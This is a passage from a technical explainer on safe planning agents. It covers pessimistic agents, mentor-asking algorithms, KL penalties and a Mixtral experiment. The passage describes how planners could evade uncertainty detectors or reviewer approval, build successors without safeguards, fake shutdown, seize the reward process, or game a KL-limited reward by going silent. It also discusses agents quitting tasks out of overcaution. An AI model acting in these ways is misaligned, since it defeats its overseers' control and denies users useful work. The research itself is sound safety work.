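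These agents can therefore miss complex harms. The search doesn't particularly favor harmful plans, but it does look for gains, and the only new gains available to it are those that no short description identifies as new. Some of these may be harmful. An agent could also cause harm by doing something mentors have often done, if circumstances have changed and the action now has different effects. The agent is then safe only if some short description captures the change.

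Delayed harm is harder to prevent. Suppose the agent signs a contract that bankrupts a supplier a year later, and the event to be avoided is "a supplier has gone bankrupt". When the news arrives, the event has happened whatever the agent does next. Every action then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent calls the mentor. The call satisfies the theorem but comes too late to save the supplier. The twin lowers the value of a plan that it predicts will lead to bankruptcy, but discounting makes the reduction small if the bankruptcy is far off. With γ at 0.99, an event 300 steps away can reduce a plan's value by at most 5 per cent of the maximum.

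The designers would rather have the agent avoid the event "the agent has just done something that will probably bankrupt a supplier". Cohen explains in the post that the theorem covers such events, but that recognising them may take more computing time than recognising the harm itself, because a program has to predict an action's consequences. The agent may therefore have no twins for these events. For an agent that plans years ahead towards an open-ended goal, many of the harms that matter are likely to be of this kind.

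### Whether anyone can build an approximation

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would need a computation that no computer can finish. Cohen and Hutter's is practical only with a very simple class of models. Cohen concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), that his pessimistic agents need more efficient methods for measuring uncertainty, and he develops a faster version of one such method. He described putting pessimistic reinforcement learning into practice as "tricky" in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

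A team that Cohen advised tested a simplified version, described in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Their agent had no world model. It estimated a range of possible values for each action and compared actions using a value near the low end of each range. The team placed it in a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off gave zero reward forever. Its mentor moved at random but never stepped over the edge. The agent learned to outperform the mentor, stopped asking for help and never fell.

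This confirms that the basic idea works when the agent can visit every safe square many times. It provides little evidence about whether the idea works for new events in a complicated world, where the twin argument would have to hold. Outperforming a mentor that moves at random is also easy.

For stronger agents, Cohen's post suggests training an adversary to search for a simple world model that fits all past observations but makes a given plan look bad. This is more promising than an ordinary ensemble because it looks for disagreement directly. But a harmful plan would pass if the planner found it and the adversary failed to find a model that exposed it. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the agent considers every model with enough weight.

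Ebtekar and Cohen hope that engineers can adapt existing neural networks, since some recent research attributes these networks' success to how well they approximate AIXI's ideal form of prediction. Even if that research is right, accurate prediction depends mostly on getting probable events right. The safety theorems depend on hypotheses with weights of a few in a billion or less, and a network could get those weights badly wrong with almost no effect on its accuracy.

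### Successors without the safeguard

Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor that lacks the golden handcuffs, a problem their theorems leave open. A mentor who later took over from the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their golden handcuffs agent with one that acts as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to stop anyone pressing the button, but it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent if it didn't. It might then pretend to shut down, or seek power to make itself less vulnerable. The golden handcuffs agent similarly plans as if it would never hand over control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust, because its own calculations trigger the handover and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down. They don't prove this, and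 the mentor would have no control over a successor.

The agent might create a successor even if it had no plan to escape its mentors, because writing a separate program can be an efficient way to do a job. The first time, this would be a new event, so the safeguard would leave the decision to a mentor. But the managers of a café chain regularly install software, including programs that plan deliveries and staff rotas, so the agent would soon have many precedents. It would then leave a dangerous successor to the mentors only if some short description distinguished that program from all the harmless ones. "A planner without golden handcuffs" would fail because it also describes the program that plans deliveries.

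## When caution makes an agent useless, and when asking for help prevents it

A pessimistic agent that refuses to be the first to sell customer data also refuses to be the first to sell a new kind of sandwich. This would be a nuisance for a café chain, but for an agent with an open-ended goal, it could rule out most of what makes the agent worth running.

### Good and bad surprises

An open-ended goal keeps rewarding plans unlike past ones, and these receive the largest uncertainty penalties. Suppose the model predicts that each of two unfamiliar plans will gain 10 over carrying on as before, with an uncertainty of 4. One would in fact gain 10, but the other would bankrupt the chain for a reason nobody has thought of. The penalty blocks both plans if λ is above 2.5 and allows both if it is below.

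In general, the planner chooses a new plan over carrying on as before only if the plan's predicted gain, divided by its extra uncertainty, is greater than λ. Unforeseen harm doesn't affect this ratio. If the model had predicted the bankruptcy, the predicted gain would have been negative, and the planner would have rejected the plan without any penalty. A penalty strong enough to stop unforeseen harm therefore also stops good plans that look equally promising and uncertain.

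The agent can still do familiar things better than anyone has done them, as the Mini Wheelbot did when it learned to slide through corners. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on how much the model has learned. If a new sandwich is the chain's hundredth product launch, a model that has learned how launches usually go can predict the result fairly confidently, even though the recipe is untested. The dilemma remains for plans that no pattern in the data covers, and a superhuman planner that keeps looking for gains will eventually have little else left to try.

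Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their golden handcuffs agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent can't achieve it either. Their condition on L, the size of the imagined loss, makes the problem worse. An L large enough to cover one event also covers every event with a shorter description, and successes are often easy to describe. Recognising that monthly profit has just passed one million only requires comparing two numbers, whereas recognising a death on camera may take a very long program. An agent with an L large enough for the death would avoid plans that lead to the record profit, and would hand over to a mentor if the record came anyway. Record months under the mentors could serve as precedents for small improvements, but not for a month twice as good as any before it.

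### An arm nobody has pulled

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the downside of caution with a two-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a slot machine. Each pull of an arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. All the recorded data come from one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and nobody has ever pulled the other.

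The members of an ensemble trained to predict the payouts disagreed about ten times as much on the untried arm as on the familiar one. Suppose the disagreement is 0.3 for the untried arm and 0.03 for the familiar one, and the average prediction for the untried arm is 0.6. If λ is above about 0.37, the familiar arm has the higher penalised score. The agent pulls it and learns nothing about the other arm, so it keeps making the same choice for ever, even if the other arm would pay every time.

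Their alternative is to average over the plausible models instead of subtracting a penalty:

chosen policy = argmax over π of [average over m of J(π, m)]

J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in model m, and the average weights each model by its probability. The policy can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so the agent can choose a policy such as "try the new arm ten times and keep using it if it gives a reward more than half the time."

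Suppose the untried arm pays with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely, and the agent has 100 pulls. Staying with the familiar arm earns 50 on average. The ten-pull trial earns about 79 if the untried arm is good and 47 if it is bad, which averages 63. An agent that maximises the average runs the trial. An agent that judges policies by their worst case compares 47 with 50 and stays with the familiar arm.

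The tests by Ni and colleagues showed the same pattern. The averaging agent earned slightly less than the penalised one when the untried arm was worse, because it spent a few pulls finding out, but far more when the untried arm was better. Ni and colleagues also prove that datasets exist on which averaging beats the worst-case rule by a definite margin, because a single model that fits the data but is badly wrong elsewhere can dominate a worst case but has only limited weight in an average. The proof constructs an example, so it doesn't show how common such datasets are.

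### Results on 33 datasets

Without a penalty, an agent needs some other defence against overrated plans. Ni and colleagues found that long rollouts can provide one. A rollout ends with a learned estimate of all later reward, which tends to be too high in unfamiliar states. The longer the rollout, the more discounting shrinks this estimate's influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but only 13 per cent after 200.

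The program, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models and often simulates several hundred steps ahead. It still measures uncertainty, and it stops a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the recorded data, so the agent doesn't use the models' predictions beyond that point.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots that run, handle objects or find their way through mazes. It set a new record on 7 of them, 3 by a statistically significant margin. Its average was below that of the best cautious method in every group of tasks, narrowly on the standard running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and by a long way in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9). How well it did depended on the data:

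| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

This partly fits the bandit example. Staying close to the records helps little when they show mostly poor behaviour. If they show decent behaviour but little else, the models have too little data on the alternatives for averaging to help.

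Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which isolates the penalty's effect better than a comparison with other programs. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The averages for object handling and mazes leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, standard data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
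| Running, less varied data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A mild penalty barely changed the average running score on the standard data, and a strong one lowered it by more than a quarter. In the mazes, even the mildest penalty ruined performance. But penalties produced large gains on particular datasets that the averages don't show. For a one-legged robot with medium-quality data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The three datasets that gained most each needed a different penalty strength, λ, and the researchers could find those values only by running the agents in the simulator.

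The results are weaker evidence for learning by trial and error during use. Ni and colleagues also trained a version that receives only the current state, so it can't use the results of earlier attempts. It scored 75.8 on the standard running tasks, not far below the full program, and did slightly better than the full program on the less varied running data. Memory mattered greatly only in the mazes, where the version without it scored 1.3.

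### When a trial can be fatal

A failed attempt has minor consequences in these benchmarks. A simulated robot that falls over earns no more reward in that attempt, then starts another. The agent also starts with the rule that decides which events end an attempt, so it never encounters a kind of disaster that nobody has described to it.

Suppose instead that the untried arm either pays 80 per cent of the time or ends all reward at the first pull. Staying with the familiar arm still earns an average of 50 over 100 pulls. Switching earns an average of 80 if the agent survives, so an agent that maximises average reward will switch whenever the chance of ruin is below 37.5 per cent. Counting ruin as a loss of 10,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent. The agent would then need to reliably estimate the very small probability of an event absent from its data. Ni and colleagues advise bringing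 penalties back where safety is critical.

An agent can keep the benefit of trials by making them small and reversible. The café chain can sell the new sandwich in one shop for a week, losing little if nobody buys it. This works for many business decisions, and a patient agent could learn a lot from it. But it doesn't work for a merger, and some effects appear only at full scale. For instance, a competitor might ignore a price cut in one café but respond to one across the whole chain.

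The agent also has to predict which trials it can undo, and that prediction can be wrong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an earlier method that learns reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the records, the method infers that the agent can't return from the later state to the earlier one. This is a sensible guess for a broken vase, but the method doesn't cover actions that appear in no record, and it has no formal guarantee.

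Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty more heavily where a mistake would be irreversible. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 3 from the sandwich, with an uncertainty of 2 about sales. It predicts a gain of 8 from selling purchase histories, with an uncertainty of 0.5 about sales and 2 about the law. A single λ must exceed 3.2 to prevent the sale of the histories, but a λ that high also rules out the sandwich. With a λ of 0.5 for sales and 10 for the law, the sandwich scores 2 and the histories score about −12.

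This is an improvement for harms that the designers can name, which may be most of the harms that matter for a café chain. But it requires a model with a variable for the law, which the chain's models lacked. Designers also can't assign the heavy penalty to a harm they haven't thought of. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that methods which combine optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers need extra assumptions to distinguish opportunities from dangers. If the designers apply the light penalty to everything they haven't named, they lose the protection that made a general penalty attractive.

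### Asking instead of trying

An agent that can neither try an action nor predict its result can still ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how often an agent must ask to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At every step the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, and the agent aims to make it nearly as high as the mentor's.

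Because it involves a product, this aim is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to shrink to zero. Suppose an agent runs a risk of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Its chance of surviving 999 steps is 1 in 1,000, even though its average risk over those steps is only about 0.65 per cent and keeps falling as the run gets longer.

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if they carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call *local generalisation*:

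|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, π is the mentor's policy, and k is a constant. In other words, if the mentor's action was right in situation x′, taking that action in a nearby situation x can't be much worse than doing what the mentor would do in x.

Even so, asking rarely is provably not enough in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into sections so that an answer in one reveals nothing about the others.

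Suppose, for example, that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, that this range is divided into 10,000 sections, and that k equals 1. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

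The agent could handle this world by asking once in every section, which would take 10,000 questions. But the theorem allows longer runs to have more sections, and the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions the agent asks. Such a world is extremely hard to learn, since the right action changes between sections without any pattern.

### When the questions can stop

If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern, the result changes. Suppose a café manager accepts every supply contract below a certain size and refuses every larger one. After she has accepted a contract for 400 and refused one for 600, the agent only has to ask about sizes in between. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a set of possible rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which every combination of answers matches some rule in the set. For size limits it is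 1, because no such rule accepts the larger of two contracts and refuses the smaller. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's. They prove that if this set has finite VC dimension, and situations arrive with enough randomness that no adversary can choose each one exactly, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can shrink to zero. If the set meets a stricter condition, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the situations.

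The algorithm gives each possible rule a weight and lowers the weights of rules that contradict the mentor's answers. It usually samples a rule according to these weights and follows it. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and it always asks when the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. Learning from the mentor's answers limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do.

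This result covers an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also earn reward and whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell which is which without help.

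Some guarantees can hold despite this problem because they compare the agent with a better policy only from the agent's current position. An agent already in Hell then counts as performing perfectly, since nothing it could do there would help. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this group. They instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and follow each separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell counts as performing badly if the mentor reaches Heaven.

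The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees the probabilities of catastrophe. Because the agent's behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, the safety result holds simultaneously for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition is entering states that the mentor would seldom reach. The agent therefore visits much the same states as the mentor would, takes much the same actions there, and earns nearly the same reward.

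The number of questions is the weak point. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed share of steps spent asking falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)) over a run of T steps. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 45 | 86% | 10¹⁸⁴ |

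The model of the walking robot ANYmal D has 45 variables, and a model of a company would need far more. The bounds give only the maximum number of questions, and recorded data could replace many of them. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of variables, is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The distance check also has to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray, which are similar because they usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a sound measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know what makes situations similar, but it does need correct distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has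 built. But unlike the planners in earlier sections, this agent doesn't search for plans that fool the detector, because it only tries to act as the mentor would.

### Plans that the mentor cannot judge

For the same reason, the results don't show that a safe agent can outdo its mentor. Plaut and colleagues mention a stronger earlier theorem by Kosoy (2019), in which an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The theorem assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world. An agent learning from a café manager who occasionally experiments could do far better than she does, since it could repeat her best ideas every day. But if no person would think of the best action, the mentor has no chance of taking it and the theorem no longer applies.

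The mentor could instead review the agent's proposed plans, though this is harder than acting safely. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their design with one by Saunders and colleagues (2018), in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until a program trained on those decisions can take over. That can work when a person can see the catastrophe coming, as with a robot about to drive off a ledge.

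Suppose a superhuman planner proposes 400 linked contracts that it predicts will double the chain's profits. A careful manager who doesn't understand them will reject them, and the chain will do about as well as it would have without the planner. If she approves them because the last ten proposals went well, she is still relying on the planner's predictions, and those ten successes are weak evidence about a new kind of plan.

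She might do better by asking for the proposal in parts. Some plans are hard to find but easy to follow once explained, and a planner limited to these could still be extremely useful. However, if the planner learns to predict which proposals she approves and searches for those, her approval becomes another detector that the search can evade, perhaps by finding plans whose explanations leave out the dangers.

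Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or more adventurous mentors could let their agent do more, if formal verification can show that these mentors are safe. A mentor could be another AI system, and one as capable as the planner could supply precedents that no person could. But someone would first have to show that a system with superhuman plans was safe, which is the problem the pessimistic agent was meant to solve. A mentor only slightly more capable than its overseers looks more promising than a far more capable one, because the overseers might still be able to test it, and each tested mentor could help check the next. The theorems don't show how far such a chain could go before an unnoticed mistake entered it.

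Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

When the agent can't predict the result of a plan and nobody can judge it, the obvious fallback is to do nothing. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of language-model agents, includes this instruction in one version of its prompt. The agent must quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any action it might take next, if it needs more information to act carefully, or if it doesn't know enough to judge whether its actions might do harm. The study reports that quitting selectively makes such agents safer.

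This is a good rule for many office tasks. An agent that declines to send a doubtful email changes little, and a person can send the email later. But an agent that followed the rule literally would quit almost every task, because it can almost never rule out bad consequences completely. The rule also doesn't account for the consequences of quitting. An agent that cancels the café chain's old milk contract and quits before signing the new one leaves the cafés without milk.

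The impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues depends on the agent not knowing any action that is safe in every situation. If it knew one, it could take that action at every step and avoid catastrophe without asking for help. The theorem holds because the safe action in one section can be dangerous in the next. Plaut and colleagues describe several safe-learning methods that assume the agent starts with a fully safe policy. Where designers can supply such a policy, the remaining question is how much useful work the agent does before falling back on it.

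A robot dog can usually stop safely, but a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane to avoid a crash may cause one, and a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation. An agent running a company faces a similar problem, because bills fall due, food spoils and contracts renew automatically whether or not it acts. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent therefore hands control to a mentor instead of stopping.

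Inaction can also become less safe the longer an agent works. If the agent stops on its first day, the chain's staff can go back to their old rotas and suppliers. Five years later, the people who knew how to plan deliveries may have left, and the cafés may depend on hundreds of arrangements that only the agent keeps track of. This could happen without the agent planning it, since each step could have been a familiar way to save money. To be able to stop the agent safely, the owners would have to keep paying people who can run the business without it, and a planner rewarded for profit will count their wages as a cost.

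## Agents that join a learned predictor to a goal

An agent that can't judge a new plan and can't safely stop could do what a sensible person would do in its place. Developers can approximate this with a *predictor*, a model trained to predict human behaviour, such as a language model trained on human writing. Given the start of a conversation, the language model predicts what a person would write next, and sampling from its predictions gives an agent that behaves roughly as people do.

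Developers usually want more than imitation, so they then train the model towards a goal, such as a high score from a learned reward model. To limit the damage from errors in the reward, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from the original predictor. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all leading language models of the time combined a predictor and a goal in this way, and argued that the penalty would not reliably restrain a much more capable agent.

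### What the KL penalty measures

The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(agent ‖ predictor) = Σ agent(a) · ln[agent(a) / predictor(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a supplier to the café chain is late, and the predictor gives a 99 per cent chance that the manager sends a reminder and a 1 per cent chance that she threatens to sue. An agent that always threatens has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and one that threatens half the time has a divergence of 1.6 nats. If the predictor gave threats zero probability, any agent that ever made one would have an infinite divergence.

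Training maximises the expected reward minus κ times the divergence, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that spreads the penalty over tokens, the short pieces of text the model produces one at a time. Each token adds its log-probability under the agent minus its log-probability under the predictor.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the predictor's probability for each action by e^(r/κ), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the predictor assigns a plan a probability of one in a million, the agent is about as likely to choose that plan as an ordinary one when the plan's reward is 13.8κ higher. With an open-ended goal, a fixed κ therefore gives less protection as the available gains grow.

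### How it differs from an uncertainty penalty

An uncertainty penalty, such as the one in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), depends on the reward model's uncertainty about a particular answer, while the KL penalty depends on how unusual the behaviour would be for a person, however predictable its results are. If an agent checked every café invoice 300 times a night, the results would be predictable, but no manager would do it, so only the KL penalty would be large. Signing a standard contract in a country where the chain has never traded is ordinary behaviour with an uncertain result, so only an uncertainty penalty would discourage it.

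Developers can use both. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. They show that a pessimistic agent with a KL penalty should replace the score r by

−κ · ln E[e^(−r/κ)]

When the uncertainty is small, this is close to the average score minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by 2κ. Coste and colleagues used this form of penalty with ensembles. Lowering κ weakens the KL penalty but strengthens the uncertainty penalty. The agent subtracts half the variance at κ = 1 and five times the variance at κ = 0.1.

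### A cheap switch to reward-seeking

A predictor's training loss rises sharply when it gives a tiny probability to something people do, but barely rises when it gives a small probability to something they never do. Suppose the manager would never threaten a supplier, but the predictor gives threats a probability of 0.1 per cent. This error adds only about 0.001 nats per reply to the loss. An agent that makes a threat once in a thousand replies matches the predictor exactly and receives no penalty, although its divergence from the manager is infinite.

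More data can shrink such errors in familiar situations. In a new one, the predictor has no data on what the manager does, so it has little basis for ruling anything out. Cohen and colleagues show how a goal-seeking agent can exploit this. Their predictor averages over every program that could describe human behaviour, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Trusted people choose the first actions, and then the agent takes over.

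The theorem applies when an event E has just happened for the first time. Let U be the agent's goal, and let v be any return below the best that the agent could expect. There is then a policy with an expected return above v that satisfies

KL(policy ‖ predictor) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, ξ is the probability that the predictor's models gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a constant for the code that links the parts. (The theorem as printed has a looser limit than its proof gives.) The proof works as follows:

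1. Take any program that predicts the manager's actions. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a planner pursuing U.
2. Compare their lengths. The variant needs extra code to recognise E, define U and tell the planner when its plan is good enough, which is where v · ξ comes in. If this code takes Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
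3. Compare the evidence. The two programs made identical predictions until E, so no amount of data can have favoured the original.
4. Add up the variants of all the programs. Together they hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's belief when E happens.
5. Compare the predictor with the planner. The predictor gives any sequence of the planner's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the planner gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore never more than Δ bits, and neither is the divergence.

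These variants resemble the twin models that keep Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe by lowering its worst-case estimate. But a KL penalty uses the predictor's average over its models, so an improbable model of the manager can instead make the penalty for a dangerous plan small enough for the agent to pursue it.

The agent is penalized for the switch only once, so if the extra code takes 500 bits, the penalty for switching is at most 347 nats, however long the agent goes on pursuing reward. An average allowance of 0.01 nats per action would permit 10,000 nats over a million actions. The agent can also imitate the predictor without penalty until a simple new event happens, and then use its whole allowance.

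A total limit of 20 nats could still prevent this switch, since the theorem doesn't cover limits smaller than Δ. But that limit would also prevent much useful work. A 1,000-step plan needs 693 nats if the predictor gives each step a 50 per cent chance, even though every step is something a person might well do. In this example, a limit high enough for the long plan would also allow the switch.

The result is dangerous only if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are bad. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent, because it might get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies the reward. They also show that limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse. The agent would then make only reward-maximising actions more likely, even if its predictor were a perfect copy of a trusted person.

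### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound on the divergence does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

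Between any step and twice that step there is a power of two, and a program can describe 2ⁿ by giving n. After a million steps n is about 20, and after a trillion it is about 40. Writing 40 in binary takes one more digit than writing 20, so squaring the amount of experience adds only about one bit to the program needed to describe the switch.

A power of two probably wouldn't prompt new behaviour in a real neural network. Cohen and colleagues give the more practical example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that have never occurred before, even though their developers have enormous datasets.

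Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. An ordinary language model might rule out strange behaviour more firmly than the ideal predictor would, justifiably or not, so they tested part of the argument on a real language model.

### A teacher that stops replying

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral, an openly available language model from 2023 trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's side. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

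Mixtral also served as the predictor for the KL limit. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent had found a rewarding enough strategy, and a stronger penalty prevented the agent from learning at all. They then built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a set limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

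The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents used much of their allowance on the first few empty replies, after which staying silent used very little. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents did the same with only moderate success, because their allowance was too small to keep every reply empty.

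GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained predictor's transcripts over the 20-nat agents' in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 per cent. It chose the 10-nat agents' transcripts over the 20-nat agents' in 82.3 per cent.

An agent allowed to diverge from the predictor by 10 nats in total can always do something to which the predictor gives a chance of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the predictor while departing further from the people it was supposed to resemble. They also doubled the length of the conversations and kept the same total limit, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents were still silent about as often, and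 the 20-nat agents more often, so a low divergence per token does not guarantee normal behaviour.

This result supports the claim that an agent can redirect a predictor to simple behaviour that people rarely show while incurring little penalty. It does not test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising the reward, and the conversations contained no special new event. The small penalty for silence is also partly reasonable, since a teacher who has ignored five remarks may well ignore a sixth.

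### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This predictor considers the most probable models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the predictor asks the person.

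For example, one model of the café manager might assign a probability of 70 per cent to sending a reminder and 30 per cent to complaining. Another might assign 60 per cent to a reminder, 20 per cent to a complaint and 20 per cent to a threat. The imitator then sends a reminder 60 per cent of the time, complains 20 per cent and never threatens. It asks the manager in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

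If the true model is among those considered, the cautious imitator's probability for an action can't be higher than the person's. The agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. An agent within the limit can't take any action the person would never take. It also has to be able to decline to act, because the cautious imitator may allow nothing in some situations. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

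Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator, without a goal, on a simulated travel agency where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried her about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a restaurant on about three-eighths of the steps, so it queried her on about 4 per cent of the steps that required a choice.

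The general guarantee is much weaker than this result. It limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, so the imitator must eventually ask only rarely. But with two actions, a starting weight of 0.5 for the true model and a 1 per cent chance of losing that model, the limit is 960 million, so the imitator could ask at every one of its first 960 million steps and still satisfy the guarantee.

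The proof also assumes that the models include the person's true behaviour, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate the method for language models. An ensemble is the obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

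Even a perfect version would limit what a superhuman planner could do. With an allowance of 20 nats, an agent can reliably do something a person would do once in 485 million attempts, which could make it far better than any individual. But it can never take an action the person would never take, even if the result would be easy to recognise as good. Cohen and colleagues aim for performance that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic, and say they have no way to reach the very best performance.

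### Extreme errors in the reward

Even a perfect predictor would not remove errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are not extremely rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the predictor and doing no more good than it does.

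Suppose the predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. An agent that gives this answer one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 points on average while diverging from the predictor by only 0.006 nats. It can behave exactly like the predictor the other 999 times.

The result is much better if the errors have light tails, like those of a normal distribution, and are unrelated to true quality. Relaxing the penalty can then raise true quality indefinitely, provided that true quality has no upper limit.

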